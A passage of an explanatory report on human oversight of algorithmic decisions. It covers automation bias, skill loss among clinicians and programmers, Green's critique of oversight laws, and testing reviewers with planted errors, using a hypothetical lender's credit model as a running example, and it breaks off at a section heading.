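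The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff noticed errors from a technical fault, some of which may have been glaring. Their finding doesn't show that the staff's overrides improved decisions overall. Angelova and colleagues evaluated judges' ordinary overrides of an algorithm that was working as intended, where mistakes are harder to find. A person could reliably reject absurd scores without being able to improve plausible ones. Human review would then be more useful for catching breakdowns than for improving everyday predictions.

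The better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have and less likely to overreact to striking events, which may help explain why they succeeded.

The evidence from hospital records is also mixed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians corrected most of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but accepted a quarter of them. In 10 percent of the cases, patients received unnecessary heart drugs or blood thinners.

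### Do the usual remedies work?

People have proposed many ways to keep reviewers alert, but have tested far fewer. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without evaluating them.

Explanations are the most popular suggestion, but their results are mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which explanations helped people reject bad advice and others in which they made people rely on the AI even more. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that their participants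 didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so they could see that the generic AI gave women lower grades for being women, but they still discriminated. Showing reviewers a problem isn't enough if they have no reason or instruction to act on it. An explanation also can't supply facts the system never had, such as the reason for the gap in the electrician's income.

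Confidence scores seem more promising because they could direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. The clinicians reading knee scans saw how reliable each AI diagnosis was likely to be, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on it when confidence was low. They did very well when the AI was confident, but for some of its uncertain outputs they were less accurate than they had been without AI.

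Wang and colleagues therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated from existing data that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent. They assumed that clinicians would return to the answers they had given alone, and did not test the proposal with clinicians reading scans. A 2026 simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding weak predictions helps when the human is better than the model but not when the model is better. The lender could try hiding scores between 6 and 10 percent, but only if its officers judge borderline files better than the model does.

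Warning people about an AI's mistakes is easy and helps a little. Vicente and Matute asked people to sort invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples, always for the same mixture of cells. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, those told beforehand that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer mistakes than those given no information, but the difference was clear only in the second half of the misleading samples.

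One paper concludes that developers should emphasise a system's risk of error rather than its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because people told that the AI was 80% correct didn't do significantly worse than people told that it was 20% wrong. General warnings about possible errors and biases helped in a second experiment, but in a third, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

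Participants with no information about accuracy guessed that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, which was closer to the true 17 percent than the other groups' guesses. They still followed its mistakes more often than the people who had read about its error rate. A reviewer who knows how often a system fails still doesn't know *which* recommendations to reject, so a reminder at login is a weak safeguard.

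Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation has had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, techniques of this kind, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But in the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants who decided first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation immediately. Deciding first clearly didn't protect those participants, though it may not be harmful in general, since each group had only 24 people.

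For the lender, this weakens the case for hiding the score until the officer enters a provisional view, because an officer can form a good opinion and then abandon it. The lender might do better to require a reason whenever an officer changes a provisional view to match the model, since a correct judgement may be lost at that point. None of these experiments tested that rule. A provisional view could still be useful as a record of what the officer thought, and entering one may help officers keep their skill.

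Careful checking appears to matter more than any particular feature of the screen. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a 2023 study of software that shortlists job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check independently. A loan officer who can open the hospital letter beside the score is more likely to read it than one who has to request it from another department.

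### When does review add accuracy?

The broadest comparison, by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Losses were typical in decision tasks, while people and AI did relatively better at creating content together. Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to reduce accuracy when the AI alone was better.

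Most of the experiments tested systems older than today's language models. Newer systems are more accurate, so on this pattern human reviewers should improve fewer decisions. But the pattern is an average, and the knee-scan AI was an exception. It was more accurate than the average clinician, yet they did better together because they made different mistakes. Before assigning a reviewer, an organisation therefore needs to know whether the person or the system is better overall, and whether the person tends to be right where the system is wrong.

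Such a difference arises most dependably when the reviewer has relevant information the system lacks. The hotline staff had the caller's account, and the better bail judges used facts the algorithm didn't have. The loan officer has the hospital letter and the electrician's order book. Without information like this, the officer is making a second prediction from the same numbers the model used, and usually a worse one.

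Extra information can also mislead. An officer who telephones the electrician may learn of a signed contract for six months of work, or may just be swayed by a pleasant voice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment believed that they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's "soft" qualities, but people making such judgements can easily favour applicants like themselves. Any additional facts an officer uses should have a connection to repayment that the lender can state in advance.

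The reviewer must then be able to check those facts in the time available. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether an intervention works. A forged bank statement is detectable if its totals don't add up, but an officer with 24 seconds won't add them. No reviewer can detect a slightly overestimated risk of default, because no document in the file contains the correct estimate.

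A lender could apply this by asking its officers whether the income figure is correct, whether a known event explains the gap, and whether the file contains a contract or debt that the model was not given. Officers are more likely to help by answering these questions than by saying whether they agree with the 9 percent, which would require them to make a better statistical estimate than the model. If the facts are correct and the answers reveal nothing unusual, the officer should usually leave the recommendation unchanged.

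## Do people keep the ability to decide without AI?

The loan officers who can tell that the electrician's accounts are healthy learned to read accounts before the lender had a model. After five years of starting with the model's score, they may have become worse at it, and a colleague hired last year may never have learned. They would all still have the authority to override the model, but they would have little basis for making a decision of their own.

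### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where computers were taking over work that operators had done by hand. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, who mostly watched the machines and took over when something went wrong.

Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine run may no longer have the skill to take over when a fault occurs. Faults usually call for unusual actions, which take more skill than routine operation. Better automation makes the problem worse because it gives operators fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

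She also worried that, while the first automated plants could rely on staff who had once run them by hand, later recruits would not have that experience. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

Skilled operators are also more confident, because they know they can take over if they have to. Bainbridge thought that monitoring without that knowledge was one of the worst types of job, very boring but with a lot of responsibility.

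Her paper is an argument that draws on earlier research, and it predates modern AI by decades. The lender's officers also get more practice than someone watching a control panel, because they handle forty files a day. But checking a file after seeing "9 percent, refuse" is different from using the accounts alone to decide whether to lend.

### Three months in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could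 compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies done without AI before it was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 done without it afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

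Even so, the study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It has no comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

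The results were also uneven. The detection rate among the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The fall among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at centres where they were initially high, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous type, found per colonoscopy barely changed.

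If AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not distort their results because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a short period. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that three months of using AI greatly reduced those skills. The researchers suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who has stopped looking hard could probably recover faster than one who no longer recognises an adenoma. To test the effect properly, the researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

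An MIT study found a similar pattern when 67 people tried to spot fake news headlines and images over four weeks. According to the newsletter AInauten, they did better with AI help, but their unaided performance had dropped by 15.3 percent by the fourth week. However, spotting fake headlines differs greatly from using a professional skill built up over decades.

### Skills that newcomers never learn

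The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study connected with Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

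The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper gives as 17 percent, and they were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, where they had to identify what was wrong with a piece of code. The programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix those errors themselves. This is worrying for oversight, because people who review AI-written code need to be good at finding errors.

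Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. The experiment also took only about an hour, so it is weak evidence of what a junior programmer would know after a year in a job.

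Shen and Tamkin expected that tools would harm learning more if they did more of the work on their own. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make programmers more productive but harm their understanding.

A second randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), had a more mixed result. In it, 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask an AI for hints. Each hint gave the correct position of one object in return for a fraction of a point, and one group with AI lost more per hint than the other. Afterwards, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group with the smaller deduction was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

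Participants who spent more of their time working alone improved most. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of hints made no clear difference. For a trainee loan officer, working on a file before looking at the score may therefore matter more than whether the score is available.

Wu and colleagues also found that people did worse without AI than their results with it suggested. A lender that judges trainees only by the files they complete with the model could therefore overestimate how well they would do without it. Competitive programming offers one way to tell which trainees can work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice website and linked them to contests that prohibit AI. The contests' qualifying rounds seemed to admit people who used AI alongside practice and exclude those who used it instead of practice.

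None of this proves a general decline in skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that unaided ability stays flat in some experiments and falls in others, depending heavily on how people interact with the AI. Companies' usage data cover far more people than the experiments do, but don't record what those people have learned.

### Losing confidence, or the habit of checking

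People can also keep a skill but stop trusting it, though the evidence for this is thin. One junior software developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said it sometimes felt as though "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". That might be lost confidence or an accurate self-assessment. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors became less confident in their own first answers as the AI got worse.

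Other research suggests that AI can make people too confident. In puzzle experiments described by PsyPost, access to a chatbot made participants more confident in their answers even when its advice was wrong. Encouraging officers to trust themselves could help those who notice a bad refusal but let it stand because they lack confidence. It could also make overconfident officers even less likely to look for bad refusals.

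Long use of a reliable system may also weaken the habit of checking. Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on this in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Assistants that gave direct answers, instead of supporting people's own reasoning, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (2024) also found that people relied more on an AI as a task went on.

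Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it's hard to judge how large the effect is. But if he is right, a trial in the model's first week would overstate how well the lender's officers catch mistakes, because they would not yet have seen a thousand sensible recommendations in a row.

### What can an organisation do?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. The lender could hide the score for the first two of each officer's forty files. However, the Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

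The doctors may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. A lender could use old files to give its loan officers feedback. Officers would decide whether to lend, then learn whether the borrower repaid and discuss the cases they got wrong. The files would have to be for approved loans, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

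Forming a view before seeing the recommendation had mixed effects on accuracy within a single session, but it seems more useful as practice. The puzzle experiment supports this indirectly. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* describes a small study in which people who turned to a chatbot after partly working through a problem improved their critical thinking. Getting people to do this is difficult. According to Communications of the ACM, participants in Zana Buçinca's experiments disliked features that made them think first, and the features most helped people who already tended to reason carefully. If the lender made this step optional, the officers who needed it most would probably skip it. Officers would more easily accept a requirement to do it for four files a day than for all forty.

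Training on known errors could prepare officers for faults they rarely see. They might work through thirty old files, some with forged bank statements or incomes that a faulty data feed had recorded as zero. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general ways to investigate problems. She also warned against artificially raising a working system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A few test files in the daily queue are probably harmless if officers know about them, but too many would teach officers to distrust a model that is usually right. None of the experiments above tested whether such training still helps months later.

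The lender should also rehearse working without the model. Suppose its ten officers need 25 minutes per file without a score. They could then handle 192 of the day's 400 applications, and the backlog would grow by 208 a day. A drill would reveal this, along with any officers who can't reach a decision by themselves, while the lender can still switch the model back on.

### Pilots who fly by hand

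Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than most industries. In January 2013, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The alert was a recommendation, but airline pilots are required to train and pass regular checks. Much of this takes place in simulators, where they can practise emergencies.

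In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is discouraging for the lender, because a loan officer's work is almost entirely mental.

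The comparison with pilots has limits. A pilot sees the effect of a mistake within seconds, but a bad loan may take eight months to default, and the lender doesn't find out what happens to applicants it wrongly refuses. Pilots also hear an alarm when the autopilot disconnects, while nothing alerts a lender to a wrong credit score. However, a lender can hold its refusals for a day while people work out what went wrong, which a pilot can't do in flight.

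Pilots also have to demonstrate their skills to keep flying. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires competent reviewers but doesn't require the lender to test whether they can still assess a file without the model.

### Which skills can people let go?

People have long given up skills when a machine did the work better. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let professionals move from calculation to planning. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor who finds more adenomas with AI to one who finds fewer without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If AI were always available, that gain could be worth some loss of unaided skill.

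The Polish results give less support to this trade-off. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, no better than the 28.4 percent before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

An organisation can let people lose a skill if they have another way to check the result and won't need the skill when the system is off. Loan officers don't need to calculate monthly repayments by hand. They also don't need to estimate the electrician's risk of default to the nearest percentage point, which they probably never did well. More practice wouldn't help when a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough. Bainbridge pointed out that people then can't judge whether those decisions are right.

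Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. Remembering the syntax of a command matters less when AI writes the code, but a supervisor still has to read the code, find its errors and understand the ideas behind it. To override a credit model, an officer has to read a self-employed person's accounts and know what normal ones look like well enough to notice a forged statement or a strange gap. The officer also has to recognise which facts the model didn't have, decide without the score whether to lend, and explain that decision to someone who disagrees. Recruits could learn this by assessing files with the score hidden while an experienced colleague checks their work, but only while the lender still employs someone who learned to assess them without the model.

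## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

An organisation can give its reviewers time, training and protection and still not know whether they catch the system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that governments had relied on human oversight without checking whether it worked. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that staff could depart from the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it.

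### Green's argument

Most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides often make decisions worse. If so, rules that allow a flawed algorithm as long as someone reviews its outputs give the public a false sense of security. They also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to staff who had little control over it. Green concludes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and show that its staff can oversee the algorithm.

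One of Green's examples comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen the system.

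He finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He argues that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court needed better evidence that judges know when to ignore it.

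The research is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He acknowledges that hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. The clinicians who read knee scans with AI also rejected most of its mistakes. The research supports treating oversight as unproven until someone tests it, which is enough for Green's proposal, but it doesn't show that people can't oversee AI.

Better training and design might also help. Green treats this as an open question but is sceptical, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. His objection is weaker when the staff have information the algorithm lacks.

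A harder objection is that while an algorithm is being tested, people go on deciding without it, perhaps badly. Green's rule requires evidence that the new arrangement works but doesn't require any for the old one. He answers that an agency can reform its decisions in other ways, but some agencies won't, and their applicants will continue to be harmed by the old mistakes. His claim that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt bad systems is also difficult to test. Detroit's leaders did blame their staff, but one case can't show how often a promise of human review leads an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

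Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is accurate, fair and transparent, and that its use doesn't cross a "red line", as he thinks police facial recognition does. If a decision needs little individual judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would have the agency rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In the mixed cases, he would also have people decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. Developers would usually run these experiments first with lay volunteers and then with the staff who would use the system.

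The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. In 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides after a public meeting. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring its staff's overrides, for example for racial disparities. If its leaders adopted the system without evidence that staff could oversee it, Green would not let them blame staff for failing to do so.

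A council vote makes little sense for the electrician's lender, which is a private company, but the lender could still collect the evidence.

### Why the override rate proves little

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises people who promote AI systems as having a "human in the loop" without evidence of what that human changes. It proposes research that would include measuring how often reviewers override the AI's recommendations. Managers are likely to start with this figure because the software already records it.

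Suppose 4 percent of the lender's recommendations are wrong, and an officer has a catch rate of 60 percent and a false override rate of 5 percent. In 1,000 files, she overrides 24 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 48 of the 960 correct ones. That is 72 overrides, or 7.2 percent of her files, and only a third of them correct an error. Other reviewers could have the same override rate with very different results:

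| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The officer | 72 | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| Someone who overrides at random | 72 | 3 | 69 | 106 |
| Someone who catches every error | 72 | 40 | 32 | 32 |

The head of consumer lending sees 72 overrides in each of the last three rows. A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either, because a reviewer who overrides 72 recommendations when only 40 are wrong overrides at least 32 correct ones.

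Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. If it falls to 4 percent next year, the provider may have improved the model, or the officers may have stopped reading the files.

An average can also hide differences between groups of cases. The ICO found that human involvement in automated recruitment could vary within a single application process. A hiring manager might weigh up one candidate's answers carefully, then reject another with a click because of a low score.

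### A test with planted errors

To measure the catch rate, the lender has to know which recommendations are wrong. It could mix test files with known answers into an officer's normal work. Repayment records can't provide these answers, because refused applicants have no repayment record and one borrower's repayment doesn't prove that a 9 percent estimate was wrong.

Two senior officers could build the test files from old applications, with the names changed. In files where the recommendation is wrong, the papers would contradict it. The model might have received a monthly income of €2,100 when the accounts show €3,900, or a hospital letter might explain a gap in earnings. The lender would use a file only if both officers, working separately, reached the same answer.

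Suppose the test has 50 known-wrong and 200 known-correct files, and the officer overrides 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. Her catch rate is 30/50, or 60 percent, and her false override rate is 10/200, or 5 percent. Someone who overrode 40 of the 250 files at random would catch about eight errors, so she can clearly tell good recommendations from bad ones.

But fifty files are a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for her catch rate is roughly 46 to 72 percent, so a colleague who caught 25 errors might be just as good. With 200 wrong files and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent.

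Her false override rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 percent. If 4 percent of real recommendations are wrong, then at the measured rates she spoils two correct recommendations for every error she corrects. At the favourable end of both ranges, she would correct 29 errors and spoil 26 correct recommendations per 1,000 files, so her review might still help slightly. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false override rate, so the lender should add more known-correct files, rather than more errors, to find out whether her review reduces errors.

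The test also makes mistakes more common than usual. If ten of her forty daily files are planted and two of those are wrong, about 8 percent of the recommendations she sees are wrong instead of 4 percent. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so her catch rate in ordinary work may be lower than 60 percent.

### What airports have learned

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

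Screeners who found more planted images also did better in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. But screeners passed only 79 percent of the covert tests, while their average score on the planted images was higher, rising to around 90 percent. The planted images were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. The lender should treat its 60 percent with similar caution, since officers may spot planted errors more easily than real ones.

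The airport's data also didn't include a usable false alarm rate. Without one, a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100 percent. The lender's test needs the 200 correct files so that it can measure false alarms.

The screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, but not which bags contained planted images. The lender could likewise announce the tests without identifying the files. Officers would probably discover a completely secret programme, and the discovery would damage trust. The most careful officers would notice first, because they would telephone a fictional applicant and get no answer. The lender would need someone to answer those calls and supply any documents the officers request.

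The organisation would also have to replace old test files. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but scores still rose, perhaps partly because screeners had seen some of the images before.

Fairness to staff depends partly on how many files each person gets. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners took about 100 planted images each, if the images were difficult enough. At that number, about 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 80 percent if a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. The numbers would differ for loan officers, but 50 wrong files are a poor basis for a warning or a lost bonus.

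The lender should use its first results to look for faults in the arrangement. If all ten officers miss the same mismatch in income, the screen probably makes it hard to see. *Covert Testing*, a page that the US airport security agency TSA had online in 2009, likewise describes the purpose of covert tests as finding weaknesses in the system, not catching individual officers.

Planted files can cause harm if the lender processes them as real. It might send a letter to a real address, pay €15,000 to a fictional electrician, or add the case to the data used to retrain the model. Each test file needs a hidden mark that blocks all three actions.

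Airports keep planted images from causing confusion by telling the screener immediately. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system that displays a message if the screener fails to spot a planted image within a set time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners who found a planted image had to examine the bag again without it, in case there was also a real threat. The lender could give officers their results at the end of each day. It should also reduce their normal workload during the test, so that the fictional applications don't cause officers to rush the real ones.

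### Checklists or experiments?

Many organisations would find it easier to complete a checklist than to test empirically whether their oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches as ways of testing compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The paper's sample checklist includes whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button.

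The lender could meet all three items on the checklist and still employ the officer who adds more errors than she removes. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, but the checklist records only what the lender has provided. A longer list helps only up to a point, because an auditor could always keep adding items about skills, working hours and job design.

An organisation can test whether its overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. It can also use such tests to compare designs. For example, a lender could randomly give half its loan officers a screen that shows the applicant's income figure beside the bank statement, then compare how often each group catches bad recommendations and how often it wrongly overrides good ones.

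Such tests are difficult for a small lender because they need people who can run and interpret them. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled when to repeat a test, for example after a model update or a change of staff. Some questions also lack a known right answer. Two senior officers who agree that an income figure is wrong may still disagree about whether a refusal was fair, because definitions of fairness conflict.

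Without clear standards, small firms might avoid useful AI because they can't tell whether they comply. Other firms could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible. The lender could make such a defence harder by writing down, before the test, what result it would accept and what it would change if the result fell short.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with an empirical test when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would keep costs down, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Choosing the method according to the possible harm would be safer. A credit model that affects thousands of people should get an empirical test even if its oversight passes the checklist, while a checklist may be enough for a tool that sorts office mail.

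### Documenting who does what

A test result is hard to interpret if nobody has recorded what the reviewers were supposed to do. Gaube and colleagues offer a template with separate parts for the task, the oversight and the steps of the oversight process. An organisation fills in the last two for each layer of oversight, whether real-time, systemic or compliance. For the officers' real-time review, the lender's entries might be:

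| Part of the template | Points to document | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals and risks, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, working rules | Decide on van loans. The model often misjudges self-employed applicants. Officers have twelve minutes per file |
| Oversight | Goals, supporting tools, people and their authority, reporting lines | Prevent wrongful refusals. Officers can approve a loan against the model's advice and report patterns to the credit-risk analyst |
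| Process | What people monitor, how they assess risk, when they decide to act, what they can do | Compare income with the accounts. If they differ by more than 10 percent, correct the figure and request a new score |

Filling in the template can expose gaps. If the analyst's entry is "watch the refusal rate", someone can ask how high it has to rise before the analyst acts, and who takes over when the analyst is on holiday. The template also covers failures in the oversight tools themselves, such as a dashboard that displays last week's data.

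Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it clarified responsibilities and exposed risks that people might have overlooked. But they were evaluating their own work, and they didn't measure whether organisations that use the template make fewer mistakes.

Their definition of effective oversight is more demanding because it requires oversight to make harm less likely and less severe. Green found that policy lacked such a measure of success. The lender should therefore keep its test results in the same file as the template, so that anyone who reads about the officers' authority can also see how well they use it.

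### Reading the records together

Between tests, the lender has to rely on its ordinary records. Each can be misleading by itself:

| Record | Possible warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | An officer closes files in 40 seconds | The files were simple, or the officer read the papers outside the software |
| Reasons for overrides | The same sentence appears in 30 files | Thirty applicants had the same problem with a data feed |
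| Later reversals | Senior officers reverse many of one officer's decisions | That officer gets the hardest files |
| Complaints | Complaints from self-employed applicants double | The lender has made complaining easier |

These measures are more useful together. Suppose two officers each override 7 percent of their files. The first spends eleven minutes per file and cites a document for each override, while the second spends three minutes and writes "good customer". A senior officer rereads 40 overrides from each and reverses two of the first officer's and fifteen of the second's. The head of consumer lending has good reason to look at the second officer's work, though it would be fairer to ask why that officer spends only three minutes per file before assuming carelessness.

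The senior officer should also reread a random sample of files in which the officers agreed with the model, with both decisions hidden. Otherwise the lender will find bad overrides but not the model's errors that its officers missed.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, similarly advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, and to have a way to re-review or overturn those decisions, for example if a reviewer has gone "rogue". It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, similar to planted files.

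These records become less reliable if managers turn them into targets. If the lender rewards officers for spending at least ten minutes on a file, some will leave it open while they do something else.

### Who should check?

The head of consumer lending should read the records every week, because that person can change the time per file or withdraw the model. But the same person chose the model and set the target of forty files a day, so has an interest in finding that the arrangement works. The lender should have someone else choose the test files and report the results.

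An internal auditor could run this test if they report to the board and not to consumer lending. The auditor should keep the list of planted files, calculate both rates, and check that nobody warned the officers. But the lender still pays the auditor's salary, so the auditor may hesitate to call an expensive system a failure.

Several groups test airport security in the United States. According to TSA's page, local staff ran their own tests, and the agency's inspectors arrived without telling local managers. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security and the investigative arm of Congress tested independently of the agency. When officers began to find the test items consistently, the testers made the items harder to detect. A lender does not need such an elaborate system, but it could ask an outside firm to prepare a new set of files every year or two.

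Regulators can compare organisations and demand unpublished records. For example, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to test regularly and review their systems for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A regulator can't reread files at every lender, but it could ask each one for its catch rate, its false override rate and the number of test files, then inspect the lenders with poor or implausibly good results.

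The people affected often have information that none of these checkers can get from the records. The electrician knows that the eight-week gap was a hospital stay. The lender could send a random sample of refused applicants the main facts the model used about them and ask which are wrong. Many wouldn't reply, so the lender couldn't calculate a reliable error rate. But it could correct each mistake and check whether the officer who handled the file had the document that would have revealed it.

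## How much human review is worth its cost?

Once the lender has measured its officers' catch rate and false override rate, it can work out which files are worth having them review. The cost of review includes both the officers' pay and the money lost when they override correct recommendations.

### A model of one review

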